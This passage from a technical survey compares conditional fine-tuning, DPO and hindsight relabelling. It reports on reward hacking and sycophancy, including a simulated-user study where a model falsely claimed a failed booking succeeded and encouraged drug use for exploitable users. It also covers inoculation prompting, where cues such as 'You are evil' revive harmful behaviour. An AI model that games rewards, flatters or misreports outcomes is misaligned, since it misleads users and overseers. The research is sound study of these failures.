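When the feedback comes from a reliable correctness check, the approval probability is either 0 or 1, so raising it to the power $k$ changes nothing and exact rounds after the first have no effect. HIR uses such a check, so its later rounds can help only because the earlier ones were not exact.

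### The reward inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the RLHF solution in the opposite direction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, and its own probabilities are enough to compute that reward, apart from the term with $Z(x)$. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over all possible outputs, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining term into the usual loss for a reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

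$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \Big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become 0.35 and −0.35. The predicted share of verdicts favouring the preferred output is then 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41. The gradient is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

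DPO needs only the policy, the reference policy and a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

The subtitle of the paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model", and the same is true of a conditional model. Rearranging the formula from Bayes' rule gives

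$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log p(c^+ \mid x, y) - \log p(c^+ \mid x)$$

where $p(c^+ \mid x)$ is the approval rate for the prompt. In the example, the third output went from a probability of 0.1 to 0.33. Multiplying this ratio by the approval rate of 0.27 gives back its approval chance of 0.9. A well-trained conditional model thus contains an estimate of the judge's taste that anyone can read off as a score, even if no number ever appeared in its training.

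### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Since almost any method has a reward hidden in it somewhere, "reward-free" is useful only if it refers to the parts of the training procedure. It can mean three things:

1. There is no learned scorer, meaning no network that turns an output into a number for use in training.
2. There is no reward in the loss. The loss neither compares rewards nor multiplies an output's contribution by one.
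3. There is no score that chooses the data or the labels.

A verdict of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong counts as a score here, because PPO can use it unchanged as a reward, but a comparison doesn't, because it assigns no number to either output on its own.

| Method | No learned scorer? | No reward in the loss? | No score choosing data or labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIR | Yes, a script checks the answer | Yes | No, the 0 or 1 decides the instruction |
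| Quark | No, classifiers supply the scores | Yes | No, the scores decide the quantile tokens |
| Chain of Hindsight | Yes | Yes | Yes, when people compare the outputs |
| FCP as an algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FCP as tested | No, the judge model also gave scores | Yes | No, a correctness check and the scores made selections |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Depends on the filter | Yes, but only formally | No |
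| DPO | Yes, there is no separate one | No, it contains the implicit reward | Yes, when people compare the outputs |

The conditional methods are all reward-free in the sense that the reward doesn't appear in the loss. This is probably the most defensible meaning of the term, but also the least demanding. Filtered fine-tuning qualifies because it uses ordinary cross-entropy on the outputs it keeps, even though discarding an output has the same effect as multiplying its loss by 0. Quark qualifies even though it relies on a trained classifier for every label. Someone who wants to avoid the cost and errors of a reward model therefore needs to check whether a method uses a learned scorer, which they can't tell from the loss function.

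Chain of Hindsight with human comparisons is the only method in the table that was reward-free in all three senses when its developers tested it. Even with this method, people's approval determined which outputs the model learned to associate with praise.

### The argument about reward hacking

Reward hacking is the strongest practical reason to want a method without a reward. Luo and colleagues, for example, list avoiding it among the advantages of FCP. The argument, spelled out, goes roughly like this:

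1. In reward hacking, a policy gets high scores for outputs that aren't actually good.
2. This is possible because the reward model is an imperfect estimate of human judgement.
3. Reinforcement learning finds the errors because it keeps generating new outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
4. Conditional fine-tuning has no reward model, so it has no such errors to find.
5. It therefore avoids reward hacking.

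The description of RLHF is well supported. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) name a second cause of overoptimisation besides the trouble with unfamiliar outputs, which is that the reward model learns to favour features that merely tend to accompany good outputs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the trained models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. To counter this, the team has a language model look for such patterns during training and write penalties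 for them.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* calls the penalty alone inadequate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a given distance from the reference policy. The penalties allow a higher score at the same distance, but they don't improve true quality.

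HIR and Chain of Hindsight fine-tune without a reward model, but Quark and SteerLM use one. Even without a reward model, the judge's approval is an imperfect sign of quality, because the judge can approve an output for bad reasons, and $p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ includes that approval too. If the third output in the example is flattery, conditioning on approval raises its probability from 10% to 33% in the first round and to 60% in the second, just as it would if the output were an excellent answer.

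This kind of error is common in human feedback. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that people sometimes preferred well-written answers that agreed with the user over truthful ones, as did reward models trained on their judgements. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed the behaviour partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Putting "thumbs-up" in the prompt instead would have removed the reward, but the feedback would still have reflected users' liking for praise.

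According to the formula, a single round of training can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 divided by the approval rate, which is 3.7 in the example, so an odd output with a one-in-a-million probability would still be very rare even if the judge always approved it. In RLHF with $\beta = 0.2$, by contrast, an output that the reward model overrates by 3 points gets $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times as much weight as it should. This seems to me a real advantage of conditioning, but it depends on the condition being one that many outputs meet. If only 1% of outputs meet it, the limit rises to 100, and every further round can multiply the probability again.

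A single round also offers no fixed scorer to search against, because the judge evaluates only outputs from the reference policy. Training therefore can't discover and reinforce a trick that the reference policy never uses. But HIR, Quark and FCP all send new outputs back to the judge. If the judge is a fixed language model, as in FCP, it can have blind spots just as a reward model can, whether it gives a number or a remark. Human judges are harder to exploit because they vary more and may notice a trick after a while, but a weakness that most of them share, such as a liking for flattery, would still be exploitable.

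### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The best-documented cases come from DPO and related methods. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their summaries first got better and then worse, as earlier work had found in RLHF. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model was the most prone to this, and IPO was less prone than the other two methods. A correction for excessive length didn't solve the problem.

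These results refute the general claim that a method without a separate reward model can't over-optimise. They are weaker evidence against conditional fine-tuning, because part of the explanation applies only to training on comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of two outputs change relative to each other. Suppose two judges disagree about answers A and B, so that each wins once. The loss is then as low as possible if the policy gives A and B equal probability, even if that probability is almost zero and the rest goes to an answer C that nobody has judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC put substantial probability on unseen outputs in a small artificial environment. With cross-entropy training, by contrast, giving A and B almost no probability would make the loss on them very large.

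Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, argue that RLHF and DPO both treat an estimated reward as if it were exact. Both methods therefore prefer an answer with a slightly higher estimate even when that estimate is much less certain. To correct this, the researchers train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which all the policies agree. They report improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Conditional fine-tuning does not account for uncertainty either. If the judge sees a rare answer once and approves it by accident, the training example looks the same as one for an answer that always earns approval.

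Evidence on flawed judges is more directly relevant, because a judge's errors don't depend on the loss function. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used several rounds of KTO, a method designed for single ratings like these. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool fails. Users tend to give bad feedback when they hear about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been safety-trained.

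When only 2% of the therapy users gave exploitable feedback, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and treated the others normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not detect the change. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to the feedback and expect it to arise with other training methods too. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which is related to filtered fine-tuning. A model trained with conditional fine-tuning would therefore likely also learn to manipulate if the judge approved of manipulation. But the team designed the experiment to test this possibility, using language models as users, feedback that could be exploited, and descriptions hinting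 that the vulnerable users were gullible. The results show that bad feedback can lead to manipulation, but they don't measure how often feedback from real users would do so.

Even a program that checks answers can accept bad outputs. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studied mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let a model pass the check without solving the problem. True accuracy was 48.4% after training on clean prompts and 5.7% after training with the loophole and no countermeasure. The paper's method removes suspicious outputs from the data before filtered fine-tuning. Of the outputs it kept, 88% passed a further test for genuine solutions, compared with 71% for a rival filter. If outputs that passed a check need this filter, then outputs labelled "correct" would need one too.

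Conditional fine-tuning has produced at least one small case of over-optimisation: FCP's answers became shorter when the requested praise mentioned concision. But mathematics with known answers leaves little room for flattery. A more demanding test would train a conditional model for many rounds on the approval of judges with a known bias, and have other people without that bias rate the results.

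## What a model learns from its failed outputs

Conditional fine-tuning trains on failed outputs as well as good ones, which in experiments has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In theory, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the model gives the same approved answers whether or not it has seen the failures. Learning from failures is still the main advantage claimed for the method over filtered fine-tuning, and it is attractive because a failed output takes as much work to generate and judge as a good one.

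### The same target as filtering

Take a single prompt $x$ with two possible labels, approval $c^+$ and rejection $c^-$, and let $a$ be the approval rate. The average loss of conditional fine-tuning then splits into two terms:

$$L(\theta) = a\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^+)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c^+)\big] + (1-a)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c^-)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c^-)\big]$$

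Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x, c^+)$ gives each answer's share of the approved answers, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, c^-)$ gives its share of the rejected ones. Filtered fine-tuning keeps only the left-hand term, usually without a label in the prompt. If the network can set its probabilities under the two labels independently, it can minimise both terms at once. The rejected answers then have no influence on what it produces when the prompt contains the approval label.

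In the earlier example with three outputs, filtering keeps the 270 approved answers out of 1,000, and a model that fits them gives each output the same probability as a model conditioned on approval. The conditional model also learns from the other 730 samples, which give it a separate distribution (0.74, 0.25 and 0.01) for prompts that contain the rejection label. The same argument applies to a scale with more labels, where conditioning on the top label is equivalent to keeping only the outputs that received it. The argument doesn't cover losses with additional terms, such as HIR's.

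Failures can therefore improve the approved answers only if training under one label changes what the model does under another.

### What the labels share

If the model were a lookup table, its failed outputs could not affect what it learns from approved ones. Suppose the table has one row for each combination of prompt and label, and training fills each row by counting. If the judge approves three of ten answers, only those three determine the approved row. The seven failures go into a different row, as would any further failures.

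A neural network uses mostly the same parameters for every label, so it can learn from failed answers whatever they have in common with good ones. The wrong answer to the bread question, "The heat of the oven makes the flour swell", is still a grammatical sentence of a sensible length about baking. Suppose some of the 1,000 answers use bullet points, and this doesn't affect the judge's labels. A model that treats layout the same way under both labels can learn how common bullet points are from all 1,000 answers. A model trained only on the 270 answers that pass the filter would estimate this with a typical error about 1.9 times as large.

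Sharing between the labels can also do harm. Suppose the score that determines an output's probability is the sum of two parts, one shared by both labels and one specific to each label. A training step that imitates a rejected output raises both parts by the same amount, so half of the increase carries over to the approved label and makes the rejected output more likely even when the prompt asks for a good one. Training on approved examples counteracts this, and with enough data the label-specific parts can separate the two conditions completely. With little data or unreliable labels, some of this effect may remain.

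### Mixed results against filtering

Three studies compared training on labelled outputs of every quality with training on the good ones alone:

| Study and measure | Good and bad outputs, labelled | Good outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| HIR, average on twelve reasoning tasks (% correct) | 67.7 | 56.2 |
| FCP, offline stage, mathematics (% correct) | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| FCP, offline stage, general reasoning (% correct) | 43.5 | 44.6 |
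| AlpacaFarm, wins against an OpenAI model (%) | 32.4 | 36.6 |

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues tested two methods on the same pairs of outputs. One trained on only the preferred output of each pair, and the other trained on both outputs, with a token in front of each to mark it as preferred or rejected. Training on the preferred outputs alone did not improve on the starting model's win rate of 36.7%, and adding the rejected outputs and the labels seems to have lowered the win rate by about 4 points. Each win rate has an uncertainty of less than 2 points. The researchers also tested Quark, but in a version that trains only on the best quantile, so its result can't show what failures contribute.

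The human evaluations of Chain of Hindsight are more favourable. Liu and colleagues compared it with three kinds of supervised fine-tuning, all trained on the same collections of human judgements. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which labellers preferred Chain of Hindsight, called it a tie, or preferred the alternative:

| Alternative to Chain of Hindsight | Summaries | Dialogue |
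|---|---|---|
| Good outputs only | 44.0 / 27.9 / 28.2 | 39.4 / 41.5 / 19.1 |
| Good and bad outputs, one label each | 42.3 / 28.2 / 29.6 | 36.8 / 41.0 / 22.1 |
| Good outputs, with a penalty on bad ones | 61.7 / 17.0 / 21.4 | 56.0 / 30.0 / 13.9 |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won 61% of the summary comparisons against the model trained only on good outputs, and 59% against the single-label model. In dialogue, it won 67% and 62%. Training on labelled failures therefore appears to have made the single-label model slightly better than the one trained only on good outputs, although no labeller compared the two directly. The single-label model also did better in an automatic test of whether a model could tell which of two dialogues people had preferred. Most of Chain of Hindsight's advantage seems to come from putting the good and bad outputs in the same sequence.

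These ablations don't fully isolate the value of bad outputs, because leaving them out also removes much of the training text. A cleaner test would replace the bad outputs with an equal number of additional good ones.

The pretraining experiments by Korbak and colleagues have a related problem. Their filter discarded documents whose average score fell below a threshold, then repeated the rest until the model had trained on as many tokens as the models trained with other methods. Conditional training used the full variety of text and labelled each sentence, whereas the filter kept or dropped whole documents. Part of any difference between the methods may therefore come from the finer labels rather than from the bad text.

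Filtering was still a strong baseline, coming first or second at reducing unwanted text and beating conditional training on the Python style task. But on personal information and code, it moved the models' predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a loss of general ability. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining, while filtering did worse.

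The results for code are harder to interpret. Although the filtered model's predictions were far from GPT-3's, filtering was the only feedback method that matched ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering on HumanEval, and sometimes did worse. So there is reasonable evidence for keeping bad English prose because of what it teaches about language, but much less for keeping bad code.

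### Possible reasons for the split

The fine-tuning studies differ in several ways at once:

| | HIR | FCP, offline stage | AlpacaFarm | Chain of Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of labelled failures | Large gain | Small loss | Loss | Small gain with single labels |
| Contrastive loss | Yes | No | No | No |
| New samples during training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Source of the labels | Answer key | Language model | Simulated comparisons, 25% of them flipped | People |
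| Model size (parameters) | Under 1 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion | 6 billion for GPT-J |

HIR's contrastive loss is a strong candidate for explaining its lead over the filtered baseline, because it lets failures directly affect the model's behaviour under the approved condition. But Zhang and colleagues did not test HIR without that loss. Repeated sampling can't explain the lead on its own, since the filtered baseline also sampled from the model during training. It could have enlarged a small advantage, because a slightly better model produces more right answers for the next round of training. FCP improved a great deal once it began sampling new answers, but Luo and colleagues did not test filtered fine-tuning with new sampling, so that gain isn't evidence that training on failures helps.

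Label noise probably matters too. Luo and colleagues attribute offline FCP's small deficit to it, and their filter used a correctness check, which is more reliable than a language model's remarks. In AlpacaFarm, the flipped comparisons hurt both methods. They may have hurt conditioning more, because noise makes the text under the two labels more alike, so the network learns less of a difference between them. Labels taken from comparisons are also misleading when both outputs are good.

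Model size doesn't explain the pattern. On summarisation, Chain of Hindsight was slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning for small models and better for large ones, which suggests that a model needs some ability before it can use the contrast. Yet HIR's large gain came with small models, and conditioning failed in AlpacaFarm with a model slightly larger than GPT-J.

The type of task may matter just as much. If a question has five options, learning that one is wrong leaves only four. HIR gained most on questions with five or seven options, and it tied with filtering on word sorting, where ruling out one wrong order leaves almost all the others. Learning that one proof is incorrect or one reply is dull also rules out very little. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it.

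### Lowering the probability of a failure

Reinforcement learning uses failures more directly. Luo and colleagues point out that cross-entropy training on a model's own samples is the same as a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. This makes it possible to compare methods by the weight each one gives to imitating an output:

| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|
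| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 1, with approval in the prompt | 1, with rejection in the prompt |
| GRPO, with one success in a group of four | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Training with a negative weight lowers a failed output's probability under the prompt that people will use. Suppose a policy gives three outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first one fails with an advantage of −0.58. An update with a step size of 1 on the outputs' scores changes the probabilities to about 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. Most of the freed probability goes to the second output because it was already more likely than the third, even though the third could be by far the best. The policy can learn what to avoid from a failure, but it still has to be trained on successes to learn what to do instead.

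Supervised training can also make bad outputs less likely by using an unlikelihood loss. For each token of a bad output, this loss adds $-\log(1 - \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}))$, which falls as the token becomes less probable. In the last row of the Chain of Hindsight table, this penalty did much worse than leaving the bad outputs out. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, it gave the best protection against prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but the worst against prompts designed to extract personal information, and it had the lowest scores on HumanEval.

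A likely reason is that most tokens in a bad output are fine. In the summary "My flatmate eats my food, so I'm moving out", only the ending is wrong, but the loss makes the correct beginning less likely too. GRPO also gives every token of a failed output the same negative weight. However, if a successful output in the same group begins the same way, its positive weight partly offsets this effect.

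HIR's contrastive term imitates the downward push in a gentler form. In the golfer puzzle, (A) is wrong. Suppose the model gives (A) a probability of 0.7 when the instruction asks for a wrong answer and 0.3 when it asks for a correct one, and the batch contains only these two prompts. The contrastive loss for (A) is then

$$-\log \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3} \approx 0.36$$

Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of (A) under the "correct" instruction is $0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3$, so training pushes that log-probability down with a weight of 0.3, much as a negative advantage would. The weight shrinks as (A) becomes less likely under the "correct" instruction, so the push fades without the fixed margin that PPO needs to limit the change.

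The push also depends on the batch, because the sum in the denominator includes the golfer question with the "correct" instruction only if the batch contains a successful attempt at that question. If every attempt failed, the wrong answers can become less likely under that instruction only if the model generalises from other questions.

### Bad output on request

A model trained on labelled failures also learns to fail when prompted to, as FCP did when its prompt contained a damning remark. Luo and colleagues note that asking for bad output is rarely useful. This is true for ordinary users, but if the failures were toxic or manipulative, someone with bad intentions could use the label to produce more of them.

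The added risk depends partly on who controls the prompt. A company that runs the model on its own servers can put the approved label in front of every request and block a special "bad" token. It can't easily block HIR's plain-English instruction to give a wrong answer, because users can phrase the same request in many ways. If the weights are public, neither measure helps. Filtering reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When Korbak and colleagues ran ten rounds of automated attacks on their models, the models trained with filtering and conditional training resisted them best overall, but attacks on every type of model were still getting more successful at the end.

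Defenders of labels can reply that a labelled failure stays separate from normal behaviour. Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a safety technique. Wichers and colleagues (2025) deal with training data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit, such as writing code that passes only the given test. They add a request for the bad habit to the prompt, then fine-tune on the unchanged output. They hypothesise that the model will not show the habit when nobody asks for it. This is relabelling in the same sense as HIR's, except that when people use the model, the prompt contains no request for good behaviour beyond an optional safety instruction.

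Tan and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, found that traits trained in this way rarely appeared by default, which supports the reply. But the separation was incomplete. They trained one model on insecure code labelled "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It behaved normally under standard prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought back harmful behaviour that went well beyond code. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did this to some extent.

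*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews research from the same year that found further limits. The technique protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and sentences that resemble the label can trigger the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. One group also attributes part of the benefit to training with a fixed prompt, regardless of its content. If so, some of the model's good behaviour under normal prompts comes from the absence of a familiar cue rather than from understanding the label.

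*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of phrases that trigger the behaviour. It adds examples of clean behaviour under neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, and direct negations of the label, so that the model can learn that a prompt that only resembles the label does not call for bad output. The paper also tests labels that include a password, which an operator can block when the model is in use. Another group replaced the label with a small set of extra weights, which users can't type into a prompt. Both measures make misuse harder as long as the operator controls access, but they move away from the ordinary-language labels that a model can already understand before training.

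## Relabelling in tasks with many steps

An outcome-conditioned policy imitates recorded attempts, each labelled with what it achieved. That outcome depends on the quality of each action, but also on luck, the goal the policy was pursuing and what happened after the action. These other influences matter little when a language model writes one answer and a judge accepts or rejects it, but they matter much more for agents, which are language models or robots that act in many steps. Some researchers now rewrite an agent's whole task to fit what it did in a failed attempt, much as hindsight experience replay replaces a missed target with the one that was reached.

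### When luck looks like skill

Suppose a policy can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1. If the training data contains 500 tries of each, about 50 of the gambles gave 10 and no safe action did. A policy trained on these labels therefore gambles whenever the operator asks for 10, and its average reward is 1 instead of 5. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the policy has correctly learned which action comes before a reward of 10.

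In this case the operator could ask for 5 instead. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which no request works. For instance, suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the policy that collected the data chose the good action only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, each action then has 90 successes. A policy trained on this data and asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, which is better than the 18% in the data but far below the possible 90%. Repeated rounds of data collection and training help here, because the good action accounts for 90% of the successes in fresh data collected by the new policy.

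When a single answer gets a yes/no label, randomness in the judge's decisions does no harm. Conditioning on approval weights each answer by its chance of approval, so an answer the judge approves 80% of the time always becomes more likely relative to one approved 50% of the time, even if the judge sometimes rejects the first and accepts the second.

A model trained with a label for the top tenth of scores can learn to favour an answer with a lower average score. Suppose a model writes two answers equally often. The judge always gives the first a 7, but gives the second a 9 a fifth of the time and a 4 otherwise, for an average of 5. The 9s make up the top tenth of all scores, so a model asked for the top tenth would write only the second answer. This can happen only if the judge's scores vary for the same text, as people's often do. Quark avoids the problem because its quantile labels come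 from a fixed classifier.

One remedy is to label each action by its advantage. In the first example, a policy that picks each action half the time earns 3 on average, so the safe action has an advantage of +2 and the gamble −2. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage would then choose the safe action. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used this kind of conditioning for robot policies. But the advantage must be averaged over many attempts, which usually requires a value network, so the remedy brings back a learned scorer.

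### Pooling attempts at different goals

A different problem arises when a policy collects data while pursuing several goals. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that relabelled imitation amounts to two steps. The first pools all the actions the policy took in a given situation, whichever goal it was pursuing. The second makes each action more or less likely according to how often it led to the requested goal. The second step always improves on the pooled behaviour, but that behaviour can be worse than what the policy already did for the requested goal.

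An invented example shows the effect. Action 1 reaches goal X 60% of the time and goal Y otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. The policy starts out as the best possible one. It always takes action 1 when asked for X and action 2 when asked for Y, so it succeeds 60% of the time. It then attempts both goals equally often, and a program relabels each attempt with the goal it reached. Of the attempts labelled X, 60% used action 1 and 40% used action 2. A policy trained to imitate them reaches X only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time, and further rounds of training leave it at 52%.

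In the paper's example, which has continuous actions, the policy loses about 13% of its reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that in some environments every further round lowers the chance of success, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. This is a problem for goal-conditioned supervised learning, whose inventors considered repeated rounds necessary for good performance.

The correction is to train a second policy $\pi_N$ on the same data without any goal, so that it learns the pooled proportions. The old policy is then reweighted by the ratio of the two new ones:

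$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $\pi$ is the policy from relabelled imitation. In the example, the ratio for goal X is $0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2$ for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. The old policy never took action 2 when asked for X, so the new policy keeps taking action 1 and still succeeds 60% of the time. To guarantee a nearly optimal policy, the procedure must also discard any relabelled attempt unless the policy would have been about as likely to produce it when asked for the goal it reached as when asked for the original goal. Eysenbach and colleagues found this filter unnecessary in practice and left it out of their main experiments.

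On the standard goal-reaching benchmark, the correction produced a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the team made some actions much more common than others, and 62% when it did the same with goals. The original tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform.

The pooling problem disappears if only one outcome matters and the policy always pursues it while collecting data. Repeated rounds then lead to the best policy if training is exact. HIR meets the single-outcome condition because it always asks for a correct answer. Quark also meets it after its first round, but a model that practises many different goals does not.

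### What the data must contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also worked out when asking for a high return succeeds. Suppose an attempt has $H$ steps, each worth at most 1 point. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ the share of recorded attempts that earned the requested return. The operator subtracts each reward from the request as the policy earns it, as in Decision Transformer. With unlimited data, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

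$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

With 10 steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and one surprise in every 1,000 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With one surprise in every 100 steps, the bound is 12 points, which is more than the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. If the environment is perfectly predictable, the bound is zero.

With limited data, a lack of good attempts can be a serious problem even when chance plays no part in the outcome. In one small, fully predictable environment from the paper, the returns needed to identify the better first move become exponentially rare as attempts get longer. With 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in 10 billion earns such a return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues contrast this with dynamic programming, which learns the value of each step separately and only needs each step to appear somewhere in the data.

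A similar effect appeared in a simulation where a point moved randomly across a plane, earning a reward in a central goal area and a penalty in a ring around it. Hardly any recorded attempt had a positive total, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn one. The policies did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal. The theory also predicts that conditioning on a return beats imitating only the best attempts if the poor ones still contain useful information about how to act.

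Operators may also request a higher return than any recorded attempt achieved, hoping to surpass the data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover tested this on simulated walking in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The simple networks of Emmons and colleagues achieved returns that tracked the request up to roughly the best recorded return. Those trained on poor data performed much worse when the request went beyond that point.

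Decision Transformer stayed fairly steady, apparently because the request is a separate token that it can ignore. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the request with the state, its performance fell too. They then gave good attempts more weight in training. For the simple networks, they also raised the requests on these attempts and trained the policy to keep the same actions. On locomotion tasks, the simple networks improved by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8%. A language model also receives the request as separate tokens, so it might ignore an unrealistic one, but that is a guess from much smaller models.

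### Joining the good parts of different attempts

Suppose two recorded attempts pass through the same halfway state. The first earns 6 points before that state and 2 after it, and the second earns 2 before it and 5 after it. The best plan would combine the first half of the first attempt with the second half of the second and earn 11 points. But a policy asked for 8 points, the best recorded total, has only 2 left to earn after earning 6, so it copies the first attempt's poor ending.

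Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, set the requested return at each step to the best return that any recorded attempt earned from the current state onwards. At the halfway state this is 5, so the policy switches to the second attempt's ending and earns 11. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the usual subtraction rule. This guarantee seems to depend on a predictable environment, because the best recorded return may have come from luck. In the choice between 5 and the gamble, for example, the method would request 10.

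Even when chance plays no part in the results, the method can miss the best combination of steps. If the two attempts had earned 6 + 1 and 3 + 5, the policy would start with a target of 8, follow the second attempt and never combine the 6 and the 5 to earn 11. The researchers show that a version that considers several steps at once can reach the best policy the data supports. Previously only dynamic programming could do this, and looking further ahead makes the method more like dynamic programming.

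### Single answers and agents

The problems apply unequally to the two settings:

| Problem | Single answer | Agent with many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Comes only from an inconsistent judge, and is harmless with a yes/no label | Also comes from changing websites, failing tools and other people |
| Pooled goals | Absent if the model always asks for approval when it samples new answers | Likely if the agent practises many tasks |
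| Too few good attempts | Serious for hard tasks, such as word sorting in the HIR experiment | Usually worse, because every extra step is a chance to fail |
| Joining attempts | Rarely possible in the strict sense, because two answers share a state only while their text is identical | Often possible, because different routes can lead to the same web page |
| Asking for too much | Avoidable with a fixed set of labels | Likely if the operator chooses a numerical return |

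The lack of good attempts is the most immediate of these problems for agents. In *Hindsight Planner*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a planner that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 12-step plan only 28% of the time. A weak agent therefore fails most of its tasks, and labelling these attempts as failures doesn't show it how to succeed. Replacing the original task with one the agent did complete can turn some of them into successful examples.

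### A new task for a failed run

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, does this for language models that use websites and online tools. The record of the failed run stays the same, and a language model writes a task that the run did complete. The procedure has five steps:

1. A detector classifies the failure. It discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations, and runs that produced nothing useful.
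2. A summary lists what the run actually achieved, based only on what the websites or tools returned.
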